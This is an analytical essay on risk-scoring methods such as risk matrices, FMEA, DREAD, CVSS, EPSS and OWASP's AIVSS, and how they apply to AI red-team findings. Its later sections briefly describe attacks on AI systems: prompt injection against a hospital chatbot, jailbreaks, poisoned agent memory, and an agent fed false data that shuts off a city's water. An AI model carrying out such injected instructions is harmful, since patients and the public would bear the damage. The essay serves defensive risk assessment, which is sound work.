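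Findings A to D follow the same pattern, with prevalence rising as severity falls. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern to be common because risk management has made the most serious hazards rarer. AI developers presumably produce it too when they train hardest against the most serious requests. Cox, though critical of matrices in some settings, calls them very useful when probability and consequence rise together, in a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes.

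Vatanpour and colleagues tested this concern on twelve infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), yet the matrix still correctly ranked the Medium infections above the Low ones. It ranked a lower risk above a higher one only after the researchers added invented infections to fill a gap in the data. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

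The yardstick for judging the matrix is also somewhat suspect. Each severity category has a value ten times the one below, from 10 to 100,000. HIV then has a risk of 0.1 (100,000 × 0.000001), while TT virus, in the mildest category, has a risk of 3 (10 × 0.3). This makes a virus that needs little or no treatment 30 times the risk that HIV is. If that ranking seems absurd, the problem is the severity values, and the matrix can hardly be faulted for producing a different ranking.

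A matrix that satisfied Cox would not help finding A. Cox set three conditions:

- the top-rated cells must hold larger risks than the bottom-rated ones
- a small rise in severity and probability must not take a risk straight from the bottom rating to the top
- equal risks should get equal ratings, at least at the two extremes

Together, Cox's conditions require every cell in the least likely row to have the lowest rating, even the one for the most severe harm. That row includes probabilities down to zero, and near zero the product is also close to zero however severe the harm, because severity on Cox's scale stops at 1. MIL-STD-882E rates an improbable catastrophe Medium, which keeps rare disasters from getting the lowest rating but violates Cox's conditions.

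Even a consistent matrix rates one finding at a time. According to the international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote, one limit of the method is that nobody can say how many Low risks make a Medium one. A red team with thirty Low findings still needs another rule to reach its verdict.

### The Risk Priority Number

Carmakers have the longest record of multiplying ratings, but have since stopped. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways a part or process can fail and rate each one from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A 10 for detection means the checks would probably miss the fault. Multiplying the three ratings gives the Risk Priority Number, which ranges from 1 to 1,000.

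Very different failures can get the same score. For example, 21 combinations of severity, occurrence and detection ratings give a score of 80. They include a failure of the highest severity that hardly ever occurs (10 × 1 × 8) and a trivial one that occurs all the time (1 × 10 × 8), both fairly hard to detect. AIAG and VDA (2019), the US and German car-industry bodies, also use 80 as an example in their slides and add that the product weights each factor equally.

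The scale also has large gaps. Only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, because a product of three ratings cannot have a prime factor above 7. No score falls between 810 and 900 or between 900 and 1,000. A drop from 1,000 to 900 is therefore a one-step change in one rating, while a drop from 100 to 90 may involve changes in all three.

The occurrence ratings corresponded to known probabilities. According to Quality Digest (2020), the older manuals gave a 10 to any failure with a probability of 50% or more. If the ratings had been proportional to probability, a 1 would have meant 5%, which no carmaker would consider rare. Multiplying the ratings therefore discarded much of the information the engineers had about real frequencies.

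Thresholds made this worse. Suppose a company acts on every failure that scores 100 or more. It would not have to act on a failure rated 10 for severity and 3 on the other two scales, which scores 90, but it would have to act on a mild one rated 3 for severity and 6 on the others, which scores 108. SAE, an engineering standards body, had already played down such thresholds in its 2009 standard, about forty years after the car industry took up FMEA.

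The two industry bodies replaced the Risk Priority Number with Action Priority, a set of lookup tables, in their first joint handbook, which AIAG (2019) announced on 3 June 2019. They wrote the handbook mainly to merge two regional manuals. Engineers still rate severity, occurrence and detection, but they now use the tables to combine the ratings instead of multiplying them.

### DREAD

Microsoft's 2003 guide *Threat Modeling* scores a software threat by multiplying its probability by its damage potential, each rated from 1 to 10. The guide notes that a near-certain nuisance (10 × 1) then scores the same as a very unlikely catastrophe (1 × 10). Its objection to simple ratings, however, is that team members usually disagreed about them, and it adds more dimensions to address this.

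The result was DREAD, which stands for damage potential, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Raters score each from 1 to 3 and add the five scores. Totals of 12 to 15 are High, 8 to 11 Medium and 5 to 7 Low. Even with adding instead of multiplying, a severe threat can still be rated Low, because one with maximum damage and the lowest score on everything else totals 7.

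It also didn't settle the arguments between raters. Shostack, who ran Microsoft's threat-modelling process at the time, objected in his 2008 account *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* that DREAD added up numbers without defining their scales, which could make a judgement look like a calculation. The guide supports his objection, since one sentence sets High at 1 and Low at 3, and the table below it reverses them.

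Shostack + Friends Blog's *The DREAD Pirates* describes how DREAD scoring worked in practice. Raters could not agree on what separated a 6 from a 7, but with a cut-off at 6.5 that difference determined whether anyone fixed the bug. The discoverability score could jump from 1 to 10 overnight if somebody published the flaw. Microsoft also had separate rules for bugs that outsiders reported, and these repeatedly conflicted with DREAD. The company replaced DREAD with a "bug bar", a list that ties types of bug to required responses. Jailbreaks have the same problem with discoverability, since one forum post can turn an obscure technique into a common one.

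Microsoft's *DREAD and the PHB*, a 2007 post by David LeBlanc, who had co-written the book that made DREAD known, offers a milder view. LeBlanc thought DREAD was a reasonable start on describing a vulnerability, but it left out whether anyone was attacking and what they stood to gain, which makers of mass-market software cannot judge very well. He would not have scored the result at all, and suggested writing a paragraph of explanation for managers. Microsoft no longer uses DREAD, but the University of Wisconsin's *DREAD Threat Modeling*, a teaching text from January 2026, still presents it with scores from 0 to 10.

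### A hospital chatbot in 2026

Some AI risk assessments still multiply severity by likelihood. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) assesses a hospital system in which a language model answers medical questions and an agent passes tasks between the model, patient records and outside services. The paper uses an attack tree, a diagram of the ways an attacker could reach a goal, and rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5.

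Each risk can have several attack routes. To cause a wrong diagnosis, an attacker might type misleading instructions into the chat, hijack a session or tamper with the model. Nagaraja and Bahsi take the likelihood from the easiest route rather than averaging over all of them. This is sensible because an attacker will not choose a harder route when an easier one is available. Typed instructions need no medical knowledge or special access, so their likelihood score is 4.

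| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's data mixed into another's | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The ranking looks right, but almost any rule would produce it because likelihood and impact fall together down the table. Adding them, for example, gives the same order. Cox expected a matrix to work under these conditions. But a catastrophic attack that only an insider could carry out would get a likelihood of 1 and a score of 5, below all four entries in the table.

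Scoring a risk by its easiest route alone can also understate it when there are many routes. If five independent routes each had a 20% chance of success, an attacker who tried them all would have a 67% chance of at least one success. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, which they plan to check with clinicians and security practitioners. They also plan to try richer scoring systems such as CVSS.

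### When expected harm is the right quantity

Expected harm is a good measure for failures that happen often and do modest damage, such as the insulting replies. A developer can count the replies and estimate how many complaints and lost customers each one causes. Over a million conversations, the total damage will be close to the average per conversation times a million.

Decision theory requires slightly more than multiplying probability by loss. According to Wall, the decision maker must also say how much each outcome matters to them, and the theory then averages those values. In Wall's earthquake example, the same cost forecast indicates a significant or insignificant risk depending on the level of cost the decision maker regards as normal. A developer who would tolerate a million insults but not one mass poisoning can express that preference in the theory by giving the poisoning an enormous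 negative value, which ratings from 1 to 5 don't allow.

The average is a poor guide when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases account for much of the total. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 successful weapons requests cause 1 unit of harm, because the person asking was just curious, and the remaining one causes a million units. The average is about 1,001 units, but a sample of 100 successes has a 90% chance of missing the extreme case, which would make the estimated average 1.

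For some heavy-tailed losses, the mean is infinite or changes greatly with small changes in the tail. If the chance of a loss larger than x is x^(−a), for losses of 1 or more, the mean loss is a / (a − 1) when a is above 1. The mean is 3 when a is 1.5 and 11 when a is 1.1, and it is infinite when a is 1 or below. A handful of disasters is too few to estimate a that precisely, so an expected harm computed this way may be wrong by any factor. Even where the mean is known, a company or city that the worst case would destroy cannot offset that loss with better years.

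Unknown probabilities similarly make the product unreliable, because a tenfold error in the probability produces a tenfold error in the expected harm. A's 0.2% is a rate among testers' attempts, and nobody knows how many people will try after release or how skilled they will be. A small number of tests also leaves the rate uncertain. Wall cites research in which people treated probabilities below about 5% as zero, and A and most other severe findings would fall in that range.

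The Department of Defense's standard does not use probability for software. It states that the chance of a single software function failing is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot come from historical data. Engineers must instead combine severity with how much control the software has, from full autonomy to only informing an operator. The result determines how much analysis and testing the software needs, but the standard says explicitly that it is not a risk assessment. The same approach could suit AI agents, since a developer knows what an agent has permission to do long before anyone knows how often it will fail.

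Weather services face a related problem when they use risk matrices for public warnings. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes basing the warnings on probability forecasts of a hazard's severity. A red team could similarly estimate how often a jailbreak produces trivial, useful or dangerous help, instead of giving the whole finding one severity.

### Arguing the likelihood down

Someone who wants to lower the product of severity and likelihood will usually argue for a lower likelihood. Severity is harder to argue down for something like nerve-agent instructions. Likelihood is a prediction about what strangers will do after release, so nobody can refute it beforehand.

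Lowering one score can reduce a product sharply. Moving exploitability from 2 to 1 halves the product whatever the severity, but lowers an equally weighted average of the three scores by only a third of a point. Suppose the gate blocks a model if any finding has a product of 30 or more. Only the biased hiring advice (C) fails, with 60. If the finding's owner argues that few employers would use a chatbot this way and gets exploitability down from 5 to 2, the product falls to 24 and the model passes. Finding A passes without any such argument, because its prevalence of 1 limits its product to 25 even if the attack were as easy as possible.

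Even with real probabilities, splitting a harm into steps can make its likelihood look too small. Suppose an attacker must find a jailbreak, get a usable answer, obtain the materials and carry out the attack. If each step is given a 10% chance, which may sound cautious, the whole chain has a chance of one in 10,000. But the estimate for each later step should cover only people who have completed the earlier ones, and they are likely to be more capable than average. If the chances are instead 10%, 50%, 50% and 80%, the result is 2%, which is 200 times higher.

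Even people acting in good faith can rate likelihood too low. The blog post on DREAD notes that people tend to underestimate how easily others will discover bugs in their own product. MIL-STD-882E provides some protection against this by requiring programmes to document every numerical definition of probability they use and to get formal approval to change the matrix. It also doesn't allow training, warnings or protective equipment to justify rating a hazard as eliminated. A developer could adopt a similar rule for chatbots, so that a usage policy or an on-screen warning never justifies lowering a likelihood rating to its minimum.

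## How does CVSS, security's standard formula, score a vulnerability?

CVSS is a public formula that combines harm with ease of attack. Analysts use it to score vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or hardware that an attacker can exploit. A US government advisory council commissioned CVSS in 2003, and security teams have had it since 2005, when the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US non-profit, took it over. Promptfoo's scoring and AIVSS, a scoring system for AI, are both modelled on CVSS.

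A CVSS score has up to three parts. The base score covers what stays the same everywhere, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the internet. The temporal score adjusts for things that change, such as the release of attack code. The environmental score adapts the result to one organisation's computers. According to FIRST, analysts typically publish only the base score. FIRST calls the result "severity", although the score combines harm with ease of attack.

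### The base score in version 3.1

Version 3.1, published in 2019, still has a single base equation. An analyst rates a vulnerability on eight metrics. Seven of them have a numerical constant for each possible answer:

| Metric | Constants |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (where the attacker must be) | network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity | low 0.77, high 0.44 |
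| Privileges the attacker already needs | none 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| Help needed from another user | none 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability (one rating each) | high 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

Confidentiality is about who can read the data, integrity about who can change it, and availability about whether the system keeps running. The eighth metric, scope, records whether the attack reaches beyond the security boundary of the flawed component, for example out of a sandbox. If it doesn't, the scope is unchanged and the equation is:

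impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

exploitability = 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × user help

base score = impact + exploitability

The analyst rounds the sum up to one decimal place and caps it at 10. If the impact is zero, so is the score.

Suppose an attacker can exploit a flaw over a network, with low complexity, no privileges and no help from a user, and gains complete control. The impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.873, and the exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887. They add up to 9.760, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8. If the attack complexity is high instead, exploitability falls to 2.221 and the score to 8.1, which moves the flaw from the Critical band (9.0 and above) to High (7.0 to 8.9). Medium starts at 4.0, and anything lower is Low.

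The same arithmetic gives these scores for other flaws:

| Attack | Loss | Exploitability | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest possible | Total on all three | 3.887 | 5.873 | 9.8 |
| Easiest possible | Total, confidentiality only | 3.887 | 3.595 | 7.5 |
| Easiest possible | Partial on all three | 3.887 | 3.373 | 7.3 |
| Hardest possible | Total on all three | 0.121 | 5.873 | 6.0 |

The hardest attack to carry out is highly complex and requires physical access, administrator privileges and another user's help. If CVSS multiplied impact by exploitability, a flaw that allowed total compromise only through such an attack would score close to zero. Because CVSS adds the two at the end, the flaw can't score below 6.0. This keeps severe failures that are hard to trigger from being scored as negligible, but they can still rank below lesser ones. An easy attack that does only partial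 damage scores 7.3, so a release gate at 7.0 would block it while allowing the total compromise.

The score also doesn't rise evenly with each of the three losses. If scope is unchanged, a flaw that exposes every record in a hospital's database but doesn't alter data or interrupt service scores at most 7.5, which is High rather than Critical.

If the scope is changed, impact is 7.52 × (L − 0.029) − 3.25 × (L − 0.02)¹⁵, where L is the bracketed term in the earlier impact equation. The analyst then multiplies the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08. With a changed scope, the flaw that scored 9.8 would reach the cap of 10.0.

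Raters following the CVSS specification assume that the attacker has already found the vulnerability, so publishing a flaw doesn't change its base score. This avoids DREAD's trouble with discoverability.

### Where the constants came from

*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022), a study for the US standards agency NIST, describes how the equation was developed in 2014 and 2015. The number 8.22 and the fifteenth power in the equation don't come from a theory of harm. Members of the CVSS Special Interest Group, the volunteers who maintain the system, took a set of real vulnerabilities and recorded each one's metric values as a vector, a short string listing the eight ratings. They used their judgement to sort the vectors into five levels from Low to Critical, each with a target range of scores.

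The group hired mathematicians from Deloitte & Touche to find an equation whose scores landed in those ranges. They couldn't find one that did so every time, because correcting one misplaced vector tended to push others further from their ranges. The group settled for an "acceptable deviation" of 0.5, so a vulnerability that the experts considered High might score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3.

The equation is therefore a curve fitted to expert opinion. It is meant to extend judgements about a small number of vulnerabilities to all 2,592 possible vectors, which share only 101 possible scores. The individual constants, such as the 0.44 for high complexity, have no meaning on their own. A fair test of the equation is whether it gives the scores the experts would have given.

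### Testing the equation against its own experts

Mell and colleagues ran that test with twelve members of the group. They chose the 66 most common vectors in the US National Vulnerability Database, which covered 90% of the vulnerabilities scored there under version 3.1.

Each expert compared pairs of vectors on screen and marked whether one was much worse than the other, worse, or equal. Software used the answers to rank all 66 vectors, with ties. The comparisons took each expert 3.5 hours on average. Mell and colleagues then merged the twelve rankings by vote, replacing each pair of opposing votes, one for "worse" and one for "better", with a single vote for "equal". The merged ranking had 16 steps.

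The experts' ranking contained no scores, so Mell and colleagues' last step was to find the scores that fitted the ranking and were closest to the CVSS scores. The two sets differed by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most. Only one of the 66 vectors fell in different severity bands, with a CVSS score of 6.8 (Medium) and a fitted score of 7.2 (High). When they repeated the calculation leaving out one expert at a time, the largest difference averaged 0.52.

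For the common vectors, this is good evidence that the equation reproduces the collective opinion of the people who maintain it. Nobody compared the ranking with damage from real attacks, so we can't tell from this whether that opinion is right. All twelve experts were co-authors of the study and knew CVSS well. They were told to ignore existing scores, but years of seeing a certain kind of flaw scored 9.8 may well have influenced how severe they judged it to be.

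The experts also disagreed more than the merged ranking shows. On average, two experts disagreed on 22.5% of pairs and ranked 14.4% of pairs in opposite orders. One expert, whose first attempt took 43 minutes, repeated the whole exercise and contradicted the first answers on 27.9% of pairs. Another had entered every answer backwards, which was noticed only because that ranking disagreed so strongly with the others.

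The other 2,430 vectors with a score above zero remain untested. They describe only a tenth of published vulnerabilities, but these are the unusual ones, where people have the least experience and probably need a formula most.

### The Carnegie Mellon critique

In December 2018, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute published *Towards Improving CVSS*, which called for a drastic overhaul or a replacement. Their mathematical objection is that the metrics are ordinal. A vulnerability with "high" complexity is harder to exploit than one with "low", but nothing establishes that it is 0.44/0.77 times as easy. The equation still multiplies and adds such values, even across unrelated metrics such as privileges and confidentiality. Art Manion, who co-wrote the paper, compared this to adding "fastest" to "fastest" in a TechTarget interview, *CERT/CC's Art Manion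 says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*.

The critics also objected that FIRST had never justified the formula, formally or empirically. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) repeats the objection and proposes using decision trees instead, in a system called SSVC.

Mell and colleagues answer part of this critique in a study. One of its two lead authors, Jonathan Spring, had co-written the critique. The team agrees that such arithmetic is "invalid in most cases" but considers it acceptable if people use the scores only to rank vulnerabilities. Many ordinary uses of CVSS go beyond ranking, such as when a company reports the average score of its unpatched flaws.

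Mell and colleagues explain that the deviation of 0.5 measures how far the worst-placed vector fell outside its intended band. A vector that belongs in High and scores 7.1 has a deviation of zero. In criticizing CVSS's precision, Spring and colleagues misread the 0.5 as a margin of error around every score, which led them to calculate incorrectly that an 8.9 is 60% High and 40% Critical.

Manion considered misuse of the base score probably the biggest problem. Each customer is supposed to adjust the base score that the vendor supplies, but Manion told TechTarget that people "take the base score, stop thinking about it, and run with that". Adjusting the score usually lowers it, because the base score describes a worst case. Company rules that require action on Critical flaws also lead people to argue for moving a score across the Critical threshold. Manion called this madness, and vendors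 have their own reasons to attempt it.

Manion added that one equation can't fit everyone. On a safety-critical machine, a shutdown may be far worse than a data theft, yet the base equation treats the two alike. CVSS does let users adjust the base score for such differences. In version 3.1, a hospital can mark availability as a high requirement, which raises the score of an easily exploited outage flaw from 7.5 to 9.3. Marking confidentiality as a low requirement lowers the score of an equally easy data-theft flaw from 7.5 to 5.7. These adjustments take work, and few people make them.

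Practitioners were divided. In *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, Aitel (2019) recommended the critique to a security mailing list. A member of Intel's security response team replied on the same list that relying on the score alone is "a vulnerability management 101 problem" and not the fault of CVSS. CyberScoop's *Infosec pros* reports a similar defence from experts who consider CVSS, despite its faults, the best shared way to communicate how bad a flaw is.

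### When raters disagree

CVSS scores are only as consistent as the ratings people enter into the formula. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users and had each score four vulnerabilities from written descriptions. The participants disagreed about attack vector, user interaction and scope, even for very common flaws such as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants hostile code in a web page.

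One such disagreement can change the severity band. If two analysts agree on everything about the 9.8 flaw except whether a user has to click on something, the one who thinks a click is required will score it 8.8, which is High rather than Critical. A rule that Critical flaws must be fixed within days would then apply only to the other analyst's report.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings. This is a share of people, not ratings, so it makes the scoring sound somewhat less consistent than it is. If changing one rating out of four was enough to count, a chance of about 25% per rating would produce the same figure. That is still high for a standard that, according to FIRST, should give the same result whoever does the scoring.

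Earlier studies had similar results. Wunder and colleagues cite a 2015 survey by Holm and Afridi in which 38% of evaluations gave a different severity from the National Vulnerability Database. They also cite a 2020 experiment by Allodi and colleagues in which computer science students were less accurate than security students and professionals, although those two groups' scores also varied widely.

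Better training might help less than expected. About 30% of the users surveyed had never read the CVSS documentation, but Wunder and colleagues found that errors had more to do with the metrics themselves than with the rater's experience or knowledge of the documentation. Most users seem aware of the problem, since 85% considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful.

These results are compatible with the small distances in the NIST study, because the two studies tested different steps. Mell and colleagues gave experts finished vectors and asked which was worse, while Wunder and colleagues asked people to produce a vector from a description. The equation may accurately summarize expert opinion about vectors and still produce unreliable scores when analysts disagree about which vector describes the flaw.

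### How CVSS treated prevalence

Version 2, from 2007, allowed for how common a flaw was, though in a different sense from a red team's success rate. Its environmental score included "target distribution", the share of an organisation's systems that were vulnerable. Mell, Scarfone and Romanosky (2007), in *The Common Vulnerability Scoring System and Its Applicability to Federal Agency Systems*, give the equation:

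environmental score = [T + (10 − T) × collateral damage] × target distribution

Here T is the score after all other adjustments. Collateral damage runs from 0 to 0.5 and covers loss of life as well as physical and financial damage. Target distribution is a multiplier with four steps:

| Share of systems at risk | Multiplier | A score of 10.0 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Effectively 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% to 25% | 0.25 | 2.5 |
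| 26% to 75% | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| 76% to 100% | 1 | 10.0 |

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 computers, 20 of which control infusion pumps, and a flaw lets an attacker take over the pumps. Only 2% of the systems are at risk, so a score of 10.0 drops to 2.5. Rating the collateral damage as catastrophic makes no difference, because that rating adds a fraction of the difference between T and 10, and T is already 10. No flaw that affects 1% to 25% of systems can score above 2.5, regardless of how many people it could kill.

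Mell, Scarfone and Romanosky give an example with a similarly wide range of scores. A 2002 flaw in the Apache web server had a base score of 7.8. For an organisation that depends heavily on its servers staying up, the environmental score could be anything from 0.0 to 9.2, depending on collateral damage and target distribution. If the damage would be catastrophic but at most a quarter of the systems were exposed, the score would be about 2.3.

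People who used version 2 noticed the problem. In *Re: cvss questions*, a mailing-list answer about life-critical machines, krymson (2011) first suggested raising the collateral damage rating to compensate, but the arithmetic rules that out. The other suggestion, to score the few life-critical systems separately from everything else, does work, because all 20 of the 20 pumps are then at risk and the score returns to 10.0. But whoever chooses the group of systems then largely chooses the score. A manager who wanted a low number could get one by counting the pumps together with every laptop in the building.

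Version 3 dropped target distribution and collateral damage. In version 3.1, an organisation can still adjust for its own defences and for how much it depends on each system, but not for how many systems have the flaw. FIRST lists the number of customers and any threat to life or property among the factors that users must weigh outside CVSS. Rare configurations don't lower the score either, because analysts must assume the vulnerable system is configured as the attack requires.

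Version 2 is more instructive for a red team than version 3.1. Finding A, the expert-level weapons help, succeeds in 0.2% of attempts. If version 2's multipliers were applied to success rates, Finding A's multiplier would be zero, because the smallest non-zero value requires at least 1%. Version 3.1 avoids this by scoring how bad a flaw is where it exists and leaving how often it occurs to a separate step. Critics complain that this gives obscure flaws alarming scores.

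### curl's refusal

The best-known complaint of this kind comes from curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet, with more than twenty billion installations. In a 2025 post, *CVSS is dead to us*, lead developer Daniel Stenberg explained why the project no longer issues CVSS scores. He wrote that the metrics tend to produce a high score for any network software and don't account for whether a flaw affects only a few users or an unusual platform. The curl team instead rates each flaw at one of four levels, from low to critical, based on what it knows about the code and how people use it.

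The curl team refuses to give its flaws CVSS scores, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA adds scores to public vulnerability records that lack them. In late 2024, CISA gave a curl flaw, CVE-2024-11053, a score of 9.1, which is Critical. The curl team had rated the flaw low because an attack depended on special circumstances. Stenberg asked CISA to reduce the score to at most 5.3, a figure the calculator could be made to give. Within ninety minutes, CISA changed the score to 3.4 without explanation.

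The same flaw had a Critical score, a proposed Medium score and a final Low score. Security scanners and news sites had already started to report a critical bug, and some companies are contractually required to deal with such alerts within a set number of days. The curl team discussed publishing made-up scores to keep CISA from adding its own, but decided this would be too close to lying.

A single case can't show how often CISA gets scores wrong, and Stenberg accepts that many may be about right. Developers aren't neutral either, since a project benefits when its flaws look minor. Still, the people who knew the code best had already rated this flaw. An analyst who knew far less about it, and who was handling a share of more than 40,000 vulnerabilities a year, replaced their rating with a number because a field in the record was empty.

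### Version 4.0 replaces the equation with a ranking

FIRST published CVSS version 4.0 in 2023. Experts ranked groups of vectors directly, and a lookup table turns each group's place in the ranking into a score. This method replaces the equation used in version 3.1.

A lookup table was the obvious alternative to a fitted equation, but Mell and colleagues explain that experts can rate only a small number of vectors, whereas an equation can score all of them. Version 4.0 made a table harder to build by adding metrics, which together allow about 15 million combinations. FIRST sorted these combinations into 270 groups of roughly similar severity. Experts compared representative vectors from the groups, much as in the NIST study, and FIRST used their answers to rank the groups from least to most severe.

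The experts then decided where in that order each severity band should begin, and FIRST spread the groups in each band over that band's scores, such as 9.0 to 10.0 for Critical. Finally, an adjustment within each group moves the score when a single metric changes. This step still counts the distance between ordinal levels, but it can shift the score only slightly.

This answers the objection that the constants were arbitrary, because the order of the groups now comes directly from people's comparisons. The gaps between scores still mean little, because the table spaces neighbouring groups by how many groups must fit into the band, whether experts consider them nearly equal or far apart. Averaging an organisation's scores is therefore no more justified than before.

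Version 4.0 also labels scores by the metrics they use, to discourage people from relying on base scores alone. A CVSS-B score uses only base metrics, while a CVSS-BTE score also uses threat and environmental metrics (FIRST user guide, 2023). If nobody supplies the threat and environmental information, the calculation assumes the most severe values. This is sensible for safety, but it keeps scores high when people don't finish the assessment.

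None of this resolves raters' disagreements over the vector. Stenberg doesn't expect version 4.0 to help curl, because a single number is still too limited for software that people use in so many different ways.

### Does a high score predict an attack?

An organisation with thousands of unpatched flaws usually wants to know which ones attackers will exploit. The CVSS base score is a poor guide to this. Spring and colleagues, citing 2012 research by Allodi and Massacci, say that a high score does not predict which vulnerabilities attackers commonly exploit. *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* goes further and asserts that the score has no correlation with exploitation in the wild.

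Part of the difficulty is that exploitation is rare. Manion put new vulnerabilities at 20,000 a year and guessed that attackers used hundreds of them, or fewer. Suppose attackers exploit 400, and half of all vulnerabilities score 7.0 or more. A team that fixes that half will repair 10,000 flaws. Even if all 400 were among them, 96% of the repairs would go to flaws that nobody attacked.

A weak correlation between base scores and exploitation is also weaker evidence against CVSS than it appears. Attackers choose flaws in popular products that hold something worth stealing, and the base metrics cover neither popularity nor value. Defenders who patch the highest-scoring flaws first may also prevent attacks that would have made those scores look accurate. FIRST presents the base score as a measure of severity, not as a forecast of exploitation.

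CVSS can account for evidence about attacks, but that evidence has little effect on the score. The temporal score in version 3.1 includes a multiplier for the state of attack code, and this multiplier ranges only from 0.91 to 1. If no working attack code is known for the 9.8 flaw, its score falls to 9.0, which is still Critical.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability somewhere in the next 30 days. Its statistical model is trained on records of past attacks to identify features that tend to precede exploitation, such as the publication of attack code, and produces new estimates every day. Anyone can check these forecasts against events. For example, about one in ten vulnerabilities with an estimate of 10% should come under attack within 30 days. CVSS scores can't be checked this way because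 no observable event corresponds to a score of 8.1.

EPSS doesn't measure harm, so teams often want to use it together with CVSS. Multiplying the two numbers doesn't give expected harm, because a CVSS score isn't a measure of loss and already includes ease of attack. For example, a flaw that scores 9.8 with a 0.1% chance of exploitation has a product of 0.0098, while one that scores 5.3 with a 10% chance has a product of 0.53, so the second comes out 54 times as urgent. If the first could shut down a hospital and the second reveals a software version number, no sensible estimate of the losses would support that ratio.

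The probability also refers to attacks anywhere in the world, not to attacks on a particular organisation. A flaw in a rare industrial controller may have a very low estimate because few people own the controller. If a power station uses one and a hostile government is studying that station closely, the chance of an attack there could be far higher than the published figure.

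## What happens when a CVSS-style formula is used for AI?

AIVSS is a scoring system for AI agents that builds directly on CVSS. It was developed by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks. OWASP released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). That version was still current in July, when Westcott reviewed it for a security company (Westcott, 2026, *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*).

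AIVSS is based on the idea that an agent can make an ordinary software flaw worse. A flaw that exposes a company's database is already serious in a passive reporting tool, but an agent with the same flaw might read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor without anyone's approval. AIVSS therefore takes the flaw's CVSS score and adds points for what the agent can do.

### How AIVSS calculates a score

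The analyst starts with a base score from CVSS version 4.0. OWASP doesn't accept version 3.1 scores because the metrics differ. In particular, version 4.0 rates harm to the flawed system separately from harm to other systems it can reach.

The analyst then scores the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on ten factors. In one worked example, an agent runs a city's water treatment. Malware on a maintenance laptop feeds the agent false data, and the agent shuts off the city's water and starts an automatic decontamination.

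| Factor | What earns a full point | Water agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live or critical systems without human approval | 1.0 |
| Tools | Controls broad, powerful tools | 1.0 |
| Language | Plans and acts directly on natural-language prompts | 0.5 |
| Context | Bases decisions on broad data about its surroundings | 1.0 |
| Non-determinism | Behaves unpredictably, with weak guardrails | 0.5 |
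| Opacity | Leaves no way to trace why it acted | 1.0 |
| Persistence | Keeps long-term memory between sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | Can take on other roles or permissions while running | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works with many other agents in complex ways | 1.0 |
| Self-modification | Can change its tools or control flow, or run code it writes | 1.0 |

The factors add up to 7.5, and the score follows from two equations:

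uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated a working attack, and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for absent or weak protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

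The water agent's flaw has a CVSS score of 6.9, which is Medium. The uplift is 3.1 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 2.26. With no mitigation, adding the uplift to the CVSS score gives 9.16, which rounds to 9.2, or Critical.

A red team's successful attack is a working demonstration, so most of its findings would get a multiplier of 0.97. If criminals started attacking the water plant, the multiplier would rise to 1.00, but the score would still round to 9.2. OWASP defends the small difference by arguing that many attacks on agents are plain text that anyone can reuse, and that attackers can use AI to turn a demonstration into a working attack.

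### Seven Critical findings out of ten

OWASP publishes ten worked examples, one for each of its main categories of agent risk:

| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked orchestrator that directs other agents | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Misuse of code-generation tools | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Leftover administrator credentials | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Compromised software library | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
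| Failures that spread between agents | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Deepfake used to extort a chief executive | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Water supply shut off | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Poisoned agent memory | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Missing logs | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Gradual manipulation of an assistant's goals | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

CVSS rates three of these ten flaws Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low, while AIVSS rates seven Critical and three High.

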